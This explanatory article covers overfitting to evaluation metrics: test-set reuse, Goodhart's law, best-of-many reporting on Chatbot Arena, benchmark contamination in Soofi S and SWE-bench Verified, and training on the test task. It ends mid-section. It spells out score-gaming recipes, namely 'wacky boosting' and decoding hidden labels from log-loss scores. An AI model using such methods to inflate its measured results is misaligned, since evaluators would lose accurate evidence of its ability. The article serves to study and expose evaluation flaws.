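# Overfitting to evaluation metrics, and hidden control sets in data challenges

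## Metrics, test sets and data challenges

Overfitting to an evaluation metric happens when developers raise a machine-learning model's score without making the model better at the task the score is meant to measure. Machine-learning models are fitted to examples rather than written by hand as rules, so nobody can tell how good one is by looking at it. Researchers instead run the model on test data, count the correct answers and compare its score with those of other models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes this as the dominant way of evaluating models. It also gives developers a score to aim for, which can rise for reasons other than an improvement in the model.

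In a hypothetical contest, a group of hospitals wants software that finds lung tumours in chest scans. Their **goal** is for patients whose tumour needs treatment to get it early, and for everyone else to avoid a needless biopsy. No one can score a model against this goal when it is submitted, because it takes years of following patients to learn who needed what. The organiser therefore picks a **metric**, a rule that turns a model's outputs on a set of data into a number. Here the metric is accuracy, the share of scans on which the model's verdict, "tumour" or "no tumour", matches that of two radiologists.

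The hospitals have 23,000 scans with the radiologists' verdicts, and half of the scans show tumours. The organiser gives the contestants 20,000 scans as **training data**, the examples they fit their models to. Another 1,000 form the **public set**, test data whose items, answers or scores developers can see while they work. In this contest, they can see only the scores. The last 2,000 are the **hidden control set**, which the organiser withholds from developers and uses to check whether a gain on the public set is real. A **proxy set** is any dataset that stands in for the goal when someone computes a metric on it. The public set is one, and scans from a rural clinic with older machines could be another.

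### From data release to final ranking

A **data challenge** is a contest in which many teams build models for the same task and are ranked by a stated metric. The format owes a lot to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which had funded years of grand promises about artificial intelligence and wanted a way to measure progress. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) traces it to a speech-recognition programme of the mid-1980s. The programme's manager, Charles Wayne, had a government standards institute prepare shared datasets and judged the programme by performance on them. Researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. This frequent testing drove a lot of progress, but it also causes much of the overfitting to evaluation metrics.

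A data challenge has three parts: a public training set, a group of competitors, and a referee who scores their entries on test data that the competitors do not have (Ustyuzhanin and Carlens, 2024, *Competition platforms*). Most organisers use a third-party platform such as Kaggle as the referee. Such platforms hosted 317 of the 367 contests that Ustyuzhanin and Carlens count for 2023.

*Challenge design roadmap* (Escalante, Guyon and colleagues, 2024) describes how to run a data challenge. Before it opens, the organiser should choose one main question and one metric, then try a few baselines (simple or standard models) to check that the task is neither trivial nor impossible. Volunteers look for flaws, such as clues to the answer that have slipped into the data. When the challenge opens, the teams get the training scans and a starting kit with sample code. During the development phase, each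 team submits as often as the rules allow, and the platform posts the scores on a **leaderboard**, a ranking of submissions by score. Depending on the rules, a team uploads either its verdicts on scans it has downloaded or its program, which the platform runs on scans the team never gets. In the final phase, each team hands in a single submission, which the organiser scores on fresh data to decide the prizes. The paper also recommends collecting the teams' descriptions of their methods before announcing the result, because losing teams have little reason to write them afterwards.

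### Why an unseen test set gives a fair estimate

Why bother with fresh data at the end, when the leaderboard already has a ranking?

Take one model f, finished before anyone ran it on the test scans. Each test scan xᵢ comes with a verdict yᵢ from the radiologists, and the model either matches it or doesn't. The score on n scans is the average

score = (1/n) × Σ [f(xᵢ) = yᵢ],

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. The quantity of interest is the expected score, the average the model would reach over an endless supply of scans of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which the score is a good stand-in for it. The test data must be independent of the model. The scans must be independent draws from one and the same pool. And there must be enough of them. Under the first two conditions the score has no lean in either direction: luck may make it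 too high or too low, but neither is favoured.

The random error in a measured score shrinks with the square root of the number of test scans. For a model that is right 90% of the time, 1,000 scans give a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about one percentage point, and halving that error takes 4,000 scans. As a rule of thumb for contests like this one, Escalante and colleagues suggest reserving at least 100/E test items, where E is the winner's expected error rate. That means 1,000 items for a 10% error rate and 10,000 for 1%. The rule keeps the standard error at roughly a tenth of the error rate.

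Testing many models on the same scans does little harm, provided all the models were finished beforehand. Hardt and Recht show that for k such models and n scans, the largest gap between a model's score and its expected score grows only like √(log k / n). With 1,000 scans and 95% confidence, the standard inequality behind that result puts a single model's score within 4.3 points of its expected score, and the scores of a hundred models all within 6.4 points of theirs. The inequality is loose because it has to hold for any pool of scans.

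In a contest, a model is no longer independent of the test scans once a team has changed it in response to a public score. Choosing a model based on earlier scores on the same test set is called **adaptive reuse**, and Duda and Hart were already warning against "training on the testing data" in their 1973 textbook. How much adaptive reuse inflates a score depends on the number of tries and on what each returned score reveals about the test set.

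### Two gaps between score and goal

A high public score can be misleading in two ways. **Overfitting to the items** means that the score is higher on the test items than on new items of the same kind. **Overfitting to the metric** means that the score rises, even on new items, without any progress toward the goal.

Write S for the score on the public set, E for the expected score on new scans of the same kind, and G for success at the goal, put on the same scale. The shortfall then splits as

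S − G = (S − E) + (E − G).

The items gap, S − E, and the metric gap, E − G, sum to S − G because E cancels. Separating them is useful because they have different causes and need different checks.

Suppose the winning model scores 94 on the public set and would average 90 on new scans from the same pool. To estimate G, the organiser follows 1,000 patients for two years and finds that half had a tumour that needed treatment. The model missed 120 of those 500 tumours and raised a false alarm for 40 of the other 500 patients, so its unweighted accuracy was 84%. The doctors consider a missed tumour three times as bad as a false alarm. With each tumour patient counted three times, the model scores (3 × 380 + 460) / 2,000, or 80 out of 100. The 14-point drop from the public score consists of an items gap of 4 (94 to 90) and a metric gap of 10 (90 to 80).

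Of those 10 points, 6 arise because the patients and their real diagnoses differ from the contest's scans and the radiologists' verdicts. The other 4 arise because accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, which Escalante and colleagues call a common error in contest design. They give a similar example, in which sending a sick patient home may do more harm than giving a healthy one an extra examination. The scale depends on a judgement about how much worse one mistake is than the other, and at ten to one instead of three to one, the same model would score about 77. Measuring the items gap requires no such judgement, which is one reason researchers have measured it far more often.

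Overfitting shows up as a gap between accuracy and patient benefit that widens as developers push the score up. To detect it, the organiser has to compare the winner with the contest's starting point, because even a crude, untuned model will show some gap.

| (invented numbers) | Baseline at opening | Winner at close | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, score on the public set | 82 | 94 | +12 |
| E, expected score on new scans | 82 | 90 | +8 |
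| G, success at the goal | 78 | 80 | +2 |
| Items gap, S − E | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Metric gap, E − G | 4 | 10 | +6 |

Of the 12 points of progress on the leaderboard, four come from overfitting to the test items, six come from overfitting to the metric, and two reflect improvements that benefit patients.

Other papers make nearly the same distinction under different names. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviews 107 papers on failures of evaluation and puts the reuse of test sets under "internal validity", which covers problems within one benchmark. It puts mismatched datasets and metrics under "external validity", which concerns whether success on the benchmark carries over to the task it represents. Freiesleben and Zezulka use the terms internal validity and construct validity, the second borrowed from psychological testing. Both schemes match the distinction only loosely,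 because they also cover failures unrelated to overfitting, such as comparing a new method with a badly tuned old one.

### Goodhart's law

The general worry about chasing a number is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975 he told a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon it ...". He was talking about monetary policy and meant the line as a joke. In a recollection reproduced in the blog post *goodharts law* (2018), he writes that some weakening of the old relationships was unsurprising after the shocks of 1973–74, but that the worst breakdowns seemed to come in exactly the quantities that the authorities had picked as targets. The version most people quote is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audit in British universities: "When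 a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Neither wording explains how the collapse happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, all of which could affect the tumour contest.

**Regressional.** The metric equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for lucky noise. Suppose 200 teams submit one model each. Their expected scores spread around 85 with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the random choice of scans for the public set adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The top entry scores 91. Its expected score is about 85 + 6 × 4/(4 + 1) = 89.8, so about 1.2 points of its lead are probably luck. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this effect is unavoidable with any inexact metric, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest of the four to overcome, using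 a Bayesian correction like this one. The two claims can both be right, because the correction gives the organiser a realistic estimate of the winner's score, but noise still affects which entry wins.

An **extremal** failure occurs when a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at the far end. Between 70% and 88% accuracy, models improve by getting better at seeing tumours, so more accurate models catch more of them. Above 88%, the scans still in dispute show only faint smudges, and the verdict on each depends on the habits of the two radiologists, so a model that improves from 88% to 94% does so mostly by learning those habits.

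In the **causal** case, the metric and the goal are correlated, but the organiser changes the metric in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, hospitals with sharper scans have higher accuracy and also treat patients earlier, because good equipment helps with both. If the organiser drops the blurred scans from the test set, hoping to improve results, accuracy rises but the patients with blurred scans are no better off. This can happen even if nobody cheats or misreads the statistics.

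In the **adversarial** case, someone exploits the metric for their own ends. For example, a team that wants the prize might notice that most of the tumour scans come from one hospital, whose scanner prints a small mark in the corner, and build a model that looks for the mark.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric too far is merely useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between metric and goal, that is, on how common very large mismatches are. If even the worst mismatch between accuracy and patients' interests is mild, chasing the last few points of accuracy mostly wastes effort. If a few possible models are extremely accurate but would do patients serious harm, the top scorer may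 well be one of them.

### What new hidden scans can show

The hidden control set comes from the same pool as the public set, and no team has adjusted anything to it, so the winner's score on it is a fair estimate of E. Subtracting that score from the public score estimates the items gap. In the example, the winner scores 94 on 1,000 public scans and 90 on 2,000 hidden ones. Chance would rarely produce a difference of more than two points between sets of those sizes, so the organiser can conclude that about four points of the public score were specific to the public scans.

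That inference holds only if the two sets are of the same kind, which is harder to arrange than it sounds. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) divides the difference between an old and a new test score into an adaptivity gap (here called the items gap), a distribution gap, and sampling error. The distribution gap appears when the new items come from a slightly different pool. If the hospitals had collected the hidden scans a year later on new machines, some of the four points might be due to the machines. This contest avoided the problem by splitting a single shuffled pool at the start.

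Adding more hidden scans does not reveal the metric gap. The hidden tumour scans carry the same scanner mark in the same corner as the public ones, the same two radiologists labelled them, and accuracy still counts a missed tumour and a false alarm as one mistake each. A model that relies on the mark therefore does about as well on the hidden set as on the public one. To detect the gap, the organiser would need scans from a hospital whose machine prints no mark, or the two-year follow-up of patients.

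## How many tries inflate a score on a fixed test set

A developer who tests many models and reports only the best score will usually overstate how good that model is, because the top score is likely to be a lucky one. This happens even if the developer never changes a model in response to a score.

### The best of 27 equal models

Suppose a developer trains 27 models that differ only in their random seeds, and each would answer 70% of questions correctly if given an unlimited number of them. The developer tests every model on the same 500 questions and announces the highest score. The standard deviation of a single score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points, so most of the scores fall between 66% and 74%.

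The average best score among k models can be calculated from F(x), the chance that one model scores below x. If the models' errors are independent, the chance that all k score below x is F(x)^k. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) uses this to prove that the best of k scores is higher on average than a single score whenever k is at least 2 and there is any noise. The difference between the two averages is the area between the curves F(x) and F(x)^k. F(x)^k is lower wherever F(x) is strictly between 0 and 1, so the difference is positive.

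With 27 models, the best score has an even chance of exceeding x when F(x)^27 = 0.5, which gives F(x) = 0.975. This x is 1.95 standard deviations above the true accuracy, and a single model would exceed it only about one time in forty. The average best score is slightly higher, at 2.0 standard deviations, because a few best scores are very high. Two standard deviations are about 4 points here, so the developer should expect to report a score of about 74% and the model to get 70% on new questions.

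The excess grows slowly with the number of models, as the middle column of the table shows. (A common shortcut, σ√(2 ln k), where σ is the standard deviation of one score, is only an upper limit. For 27 models it gives 2.6 standard deviations instead of 2.0.)

| Models tried | Expected excess if errors are independent | Expected excess if any two models agree on 90% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |
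| 10 | 3.2 points | 1.5 points |
| 27 | 4.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 5.1 points | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 6.6 points | 3.2 points |

The right-hand column is usually closer to what happens in practice. All 27 models face the same 500 questions, and if those happen to be easy, every score goes up, which doesn't help any one model beat the others. Similar models also tend to miss the same questions. Suppose any two of the 27 are both right or both wrong on 450 of the 500 questions. Their scores can differ only because of the other 50, so the luck specific to each model has a standard deviation of 1 point instead of 2, which halves the expected excess. By this estimate, a hundred near-copies of one model inflate the best score less than ten unrelated models do.

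In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) took the 50 best submissions to a Kaggle contest on judging photo quality and repeatedly split the test data at random. The submissions' scores mostly rose or fell together from one split to the next. Blum and Hardt attributed this to the models being related and failing on roughly the same photos.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Some AI companies have tested dozens of models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that the press and the industry follow closely, and published only one score. A visitor to the site types a question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength θᵢ and sets the chance that i beats j at θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ). The Arena score is a logarithm of that strength, scaled so that a 50-point lead means winning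 about 57% of the votes. The site has no fixed list of questions, but each score is still noisy, as a score on 500 questions is, because it is based on a finite number of votes.

The site lets a developer test an unreleased model under a code name, see its score in private, and withdraw it. Singh and colleagues studied how much developers use this option and how it affects the ranking. They assembled records of about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The site's published data omit private tests, so between January and March 2025 they also ran a script that collected 5,864 head-to-head comparisons and prompted the anonymous models to identify themselves. By this count, Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had 10 and Amazon 7. Singh and colleagues found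 no private models from academic labs.

A model's answer about who made it is weak evidence. Several routing models that the site's operators had built answered that they came from OpenAI or Google. But 27 variants named the same company, many of them dozens of times, which is hard to explain unless that company made them. Many of the authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

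Singh and colleagues simulated reporting only the best of 20 variants of varying quality and found that it raised the score by about 50 points. They also tested the effect on the live site, where they entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

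Arena, as the site's operators now call themselves, replied that there was no problem because the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. The margins were about 20 points either way, so a 17-point difference is ordinary noise. But a developer who could publish only the higher score, 1069, would have gained several places from that noise alone. Two entries are too few to show how large the gain typically is.

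Arena objected mainly to the size of the effect. In its own simulation, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each raised the best score by only about 11 points. It was responding to an earlier version of Singh and colleagues' simulation, which had put the gain at 100 points. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena attributes the difference to how each simulation modeled the variants. Singh and colleagues let them differ in real quality, while Arena made them identical, so that only luck could separate their scores.

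Singh and colleagues and Arena nearly agree on how much luck inflates the best score. Singh and colleagues' formula gives an Arena score based on 3,000 votes a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. The best of 50 identical variants should then score about 14 points too high, close to Arena's figure of 11. If the variants' true scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 50 should score about 47 points above the average variant. Only about 4 of those points are luck, and the other 43 reflect a real preference for that variant among Arena's voters.

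Arena regards those 43 points as a benefit, since part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find their best model. That is a fair answer to the charge of statistical bias, but it doesn't address the complaint about the ranking. A developer who enters one variant gets a typical score from its range, while one who enters 50 gets the top score. Singh and colleagues show in a simulation that a weaker family of models can overtake a stronger one this way. Arena says that any developer may run such tests and that its policy has been public since March 2024, but readers of the leaderboard still can't tell whether a score came from one try or 27.

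A model that Arena's voters really do prefer may not be better at anything else. In April 2025, after questions about Llama 4's high ranking, Arena's operators said that Meta should have been clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). When the study came out a few weeks later, the operators first responded that they publish scores only for models that companies release. The programmer Simon Willison found this response disappointing, because companies could still test dozens of models and publish only the highest score.

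Private tests also give a developer visitors' questions, some of which are asked again. Of the questions Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reached it again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it from Arena. On 500 difficult questions from the site, judged by another AI model, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with a Meta model of similar size. Their accuracy on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, barely changed (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%). Arena objects that no human voted in this experiment, so it can't show how much such training would change an Arena score.

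The site has since changed its rules, but not as its critics asked. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every score, with no retractions, and to cap the number of private variants, for example at three at a time. The mid-2025 revision of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* (LMArena was the operators' earlier name) instead explicitly allows all developers to test several variants. It also promises a public list of retired models and the release of all the votes behind the leaderboard. In September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began to mark the score of any model that had been tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes came in after its release. Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, keeps the "preliminary" label and still allows developers to test several variants, limited only by the system's capacity.

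Collecting fresh votes is a sensible way to reduce the part of the lead that comes from luck, because nobody used those votes to select the model. The lead shrinks slowly if the old votes stay in the calculation. An excess of 11 points after 3,000 votes would fall to about 7 after another 2,000, and bringing it down to 1 would take 30,000 fresh votes in total. Fresh votes do not reduce the part of the lead that comes from having had more variants to choose from.

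### Wacky boosting

A contestant who makes 400 submissions and picks the one with the best score uses very little of the information in those 400 scores. Moritz Hardt devised a method that uses all of them. He called it "wacky boosting" after boosting, a standard technique for combining many weak predictors into a strong one. Blum and Hardt analyse a formal version of wacky boosting.

The contest in question has yes-or-no answers. The contestant knows nothing about the subject and never looks at the data. The recipe has three lines:

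1. Make k lists of answers by tossing a coin for every item.
2. Submit all k lists, and keep those that score better than 50%.
3. For each item, take the answer that most of the kept lists give, and submit the result.

Suppose the leaderboard computes its scores from n = 4,000 labels (the correct answers, which the contestant can't see), and the contestant makes k = 400 lists. After line 1, each list is no better than guessing and matches 2,000 of the labels on average, with a standard deviation of √4,000 / 2, or about 32.

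Line 2 keeps about 200 of the lists, those with at least 2,000 matches. The kept lists match about 2,025 public labels on average. Selecting by score alone therefore raises the probability that a kept list is right about any given public label from 50% to 50.6%.

Line 3 makes the tiny advantage a large one. For any one public label, the 200 kept lists give 200 votes, of which 101.3 are correct on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. The majority is right when more than 100 votes are correct. Since the average is 0.18 standard deviations above 100, this happens about 57% of the time, so the final list scores 57% on the leaderboard.

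In general, each kept list has an advantage of about 0.4/√n on each public label, because chance shifts a score by an amount of order 1/√n. Pooling the votes of the roughly k/2 kept lists multiplies this advantage by a factor proportional to √k. The public score therefore exceeds 50% by about 0.23 × √(k/n), as long as k is well below n. Blum and Hardt prove that a gain of this order occurs with probability at least two-thirds.

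The attack doesn't improve the guesses for labels that don't count towards the leaderboard. The scores in line 2 did not depend on those labels, so the kept lists' guesses about them are still random, and so is the majority vote. Blum and Hardt ran the attack with 12,000 labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The contestant didn't need to know which 4,000. On the other 8,000, the final list's accuracy stayed close to 50%.

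| Random lists submitted (n = 4,000) | Best single list, public labels | Majority vote, public labels | Majority vote, other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57.1% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 52.7% | 63.9% | 50% |

The second column, which comes from the same calculation as the best of 27 models, changes little. A contestant who submitted random lists and kept the best would need several billion tries to reach 55%, while wacky boosting needs about 200. The √(log k / n) limit on the largest error applies only to models finished before any scores are seen. Once a submission may depend on earlier scores, the error can grow like √(k/n).

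The attack also works on coarsely rounded scores, as long as they are accurate to within about 1/√n, which is 1.6 points here. Blum and Hardt say Kaggle usually reports scores to five decimal places.

### The Heritage Health Prize, simulated

To see whether this would have worked in a real contest, Hardt tried it on a simulation of the Heritage Health Prize, a Kaggle contest with a $3 million prize pool that ran from 2011 to 2013. Teams had to predict patients' hospital stays. Random guesses would have scored far below the top entries, so he started with two decent sets of predictions. For each submission, he chose each patient's prediction at random from one of the two sets. He kept the submissions that scored better than the average of the two sets, then gave each patient the prediction from whichever set most of those submissions had used for that patient.

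The error fell from 0.4623 to 0.4519 within about 700 submissions. On the contest's real public leaderboard, that would have moved the entry from 146th place to 6th. Seven hundred is a plausible number of submissions, since one team had made 671. The climb would not have won any money, because Kaggle awarded the prizes based on separate data.

The result depends on several assumptions, which Hardt sets out in a notebook, *The Leaderboard Problem*. He didn't have the real answers, so he simulated 21,282 of them, the size of the public set. In his model most patients never go to hospital, and for the rest the logarithm of the stay in days plus one is uniformly distributed up to some maximum. He chose the model's two parameters to fit two benchmark scores Kaggle had published, but he entered one score, which was the square root of an average, as if it were the average itself. As a result, about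 9% of his simulated patients have a hospital stay, of up to 61 days. The corrected calculation gives about 18%, with stays of up to 8 days. The mistake affects the exact errors and ranks but not how the attack works.

His choice of starting predictions probably matters more. He used two sets, each made of the simulated truth plus independent random noise. When one set was badly wrong about a patient, the other was often nearly right, so the attack could gain a lot by choosing between them. Two real models trained on the same records would share many mistakes. The notebook includes a warning that the improvement will be small if the two solutions are too similar, so 6th place is better read as what the attack could do in favourable conditions.

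### Reading the labels off the score

Wacky boosting uses each score as weak evidence about all the labels together. With some metrics, a contestant can work out individual labels exactly. This happened in the 2017 Kaggle Data Science Bowl, a lung cancer detection contest that offered a million dollars in prizes and drew 1,972 teams. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020) later re-examined the winning entries in *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images*.

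The teams had to give each patient a probability of cancer, and Kaggle scored them by **log-loss**, a measure of error that punishes confident mistakes heavily. If pᵢ is the predicted probability for patient i, and yᵢ is 1 if the patient has cancer and 0 otherwise, then

log-loss = −(1/n) × Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)].

A prediction of 0.5 adds the same amount to the sum whether or not the patient has cancer. Any other prediction pᵢ adds one amount if the patient has cancer and another if not, and the contestant can calculate both in advance. After averaging over n patients, the two amounts differ by ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) / n.

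The public set contained only 198 patients, and the leaderboard showed five digits of the score. A contestant could exploit this by predicting 0.5 for everybody except a batch of twelve. The contestant picks the first patient's probability so that a cancer diagnosis would lower the score by 0.00002, the second's so that it would lower it by 0.00004, the third's by 0.00008, doubling each time. Every combination of diagnoses then produces a different score. If the score is 0.00010 below the level for twelve healthy patients, the first and third have cancer and the other ten don't. Even the twelfth patient needs a probability of only about 0.9997, which ordinary contest rules would allow. Seventeen submissions are enough to work out the diagnoses of all 198 patients.

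Yu and colleagues report that one participant recovered every public label by exploiting the precision of the scores, and shared the method while the contest was still running. Several others copied it and got perfect scores on the public leaderboard. The method couldn't help anyone in the final ranking, because Kaggle released the 506 final patients' scans only after the deadline for submitting models and never disclosed their labels to the teams. But the public leaderboard had become a poor guide to the final ranking. Among the teams that finished the contest, the rank correlation between public and final scores was only 0.23, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Label recovery doesn't fully explain the low correlation, because a test on 198 patients is noisy and the final scans were newer and sharper.

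Whitehill used a batch method of this kind in a Kaggle contest on cervical cancer screening (*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, 2017). He reached a log-loss of 0.00000 and 4th place out of 848 in the first stage without downloading the training data. He acknowledges that Kaggle meant that stage mostly to let contestants see how they were doing. The attack also works when the leaderboard uses only an unknown part of the test set.

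### Keeping whatever raised the score

Few developers submit coin tosses or decode labels, but most make a change, check the score, and keep the change if the score went up. This seemingly good practice is the same step as line 2 of wacky boosting, applied to sensible ideas instead of random lists.

Suppose a team in the tumour contest has a model that gets 85% of the 1,000 public scans right. The team tries twenty changes, such as a different contrast setting or a longer training run, and none of them really helps. Each change alters the model's predictions on ten scans, and each altered prediction is as likely to be a new mistake as a correction. The team keeps a change if the public score rises and otherwise reverts it.

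The public score can now only go up, because the team drops unlucky changes and keeps lucky ones. On average, each try adds 1.2 correct verdicts. If the changes affect different scans, twenty tries add about 25 correct verdicts and raise the public score from 85% to 87.5%. On new scans, the model is still right 85% of the time. Nobody on the team has done anything improper, and each change they kept did raise the public score.

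In practice some changes do help, so the public score rises through both progress and luck, and the score alone can't show how much is due to each. The team could have limited the damage by keeping only changes that gained at least eight scans. Twenty useless tries would then have added fewer than two correct verdicts on average, but the team would also have thrown away most small, real improvements. Blum and Hardt suggest that many analysts already work roughly this way, paying attention only when a new submission scores well above the previous best, and that this may be why heavy reuse of a test set sometimes does little harm. They built the same idea into the Ladder, a leaderboard that reports a new score only when it is a clear improvement.

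An outsider can't tell how many tries a team made from its number of leaderboard submissions. If the team can score the public scans on its own computers, every training run, setting and saved version of the model that it compares on them is also a try, and few teams keep count.

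## Training for the test and exploiting the scoring rule

A developer can also raise a score without repeated submissions. Test questions may leak into the training data, the developer may train the model on questions in the test's style, or the developer may find a kind of answer that the scoring rule scores too highly. New hidden questions can expose a leak, but not training on the test's style or a loophole in the scoring rule, because both work equally well on unseen questions.

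### Rephrased GPQA questions in Soofi S

**Contamination** is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It easily happens by accident, because language models are trained on trillions of words and people read only a tiny fraction of them.

In July 2026 a German research consortium released Soofi S, a language model for German and English, and disclosed the model's training data. The consortium compared it with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, so that differences in score would mostly reflect the training data. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reported a 9.6-point lead for Soofi S on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. People who examined the training data then found rephrased GPQA questions in it, including Diamond questions, in English and in machine-translated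 German.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) traces the leak to a misleading label. The consortium's practice set, QA-base, was supposed to contain rephrased training questions from 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training questions, but its whole test is a single file with the hosting site's default label, "train", and the consortium's software chose files by label. Three other benchmarks entered QA-base the same way, but the consortium had reported no scores on them.

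Nobody knows how much of the 9.6-point lead came from the leak. Soofi S's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3 to 43.4 during the training phase that included the leaked questions. If the original comparison used the 43.4 score, Nemotron had about 33.8, so Soofi S was slightly behind before that phase and gained its whole lead during it. But the phase also added better data of many other kinds. The model gained 18.3 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and 9.0 on the science and maths part of MMLU, and the consortium's audit found no leak affecting either. Measuring the leak's effect separately would take a second training run without the leaked questions.

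The smooth rise also explains why the developers did not notice the leak. They tracked benchmark scores throughout, and a sudden jump on one test would have made them suspicious. But QA-base made up only about 0.05% of that phase's data, and the leaked questions were only part of it.

The consortium withdrew its GPQA scores and recalculated the averages of all the models without them, which left the rankings unchanged. It released a clean version of QA-base and now checks each file against a list of genuine training sets. It also screens its training data for runs of words that appear in its tests. This screen would have been weak protection here, because a paraphrase shares few long runs of words with the original and a German translation shares almost none. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a broader screen that compared 1,535 training tasks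 with 3,251 test items for similar meaning as well as matching text.

Questions written later and kept private are the better check, because having seen GPQA does not help a model answer them. The Decoder reports that Ellamind, a company in the consortium, tested Soofi S on data it had held back and confirmed the results. Ellamind has an interest in the outcome, so a test by an outsider would be more convincing. Nicolas Flores-Herr, one of the project's advisers, sees the incident as an argument for openness, and he is surely right, because nobody outside could have found the leak if the consortium had kept its data secret, as most developers do.

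### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

When the training data is secret, outsiders can still look for signs of contamination in a model's answers. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public Python projects. The model gets a description of a bug or a requested feature and has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI put the set together in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems and threw out those that looked unfair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives two reasons for abandoning the benchmark.

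A benchmark's tests can be faulty. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most of the faulty tests were too narrow. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses a different one fails. Other tests were too wide. One problem describes a single bug, but its tests cover three.

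The audit implies that about 82 of the 500 problems were close to impossible for a model with no inside knowledge. Such a model would struggle to score above 84%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%. The real limit may have been lower, because the audit did not cover 362 of the problems.

The other reason is that the models were exposed to the problems in training. The projects and the original fixes are public. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one problem when given only its ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description didn't specify. In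 its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

These two faults made each other worse. A faulty test fails a model that solves the problem independently and passes one that remembers the original fix, so the last few points on the benchmark went increasingly to models that had seen the answers. OpenAI's probing proves that each of the three models had seen some of the material, but it does not show how many points this exposure added to their scores.

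New problems with unpublished fixes would expose a model that relied on memory, but they would not get rid of faulty tests if each problem was still built from an old fix and the tests that came with it. OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI withdrew its advice in July, after five months, and that the best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI did not say which tasks were broken, so nobody else can recompute the scores without them.

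### Practising the type of question

A model can do better on a test without having seen any of its questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training. Some developers add question-and-answer exercises to the text that a model first learns from. Others, including the developers of Gemma and Llama 3, have chosen their mix of training data partly by checking which mix did best on benchmarks.

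To find out how much this matters, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took 56 language models and divided them into those from before and after November 2023, when developers began to report such practices. They tested them on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Models that use more computing power in training usually score higher, so they fitted this equation:

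accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

C is the computing power used in training, c is the level below which models only guess, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones trained with the same computing power. This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

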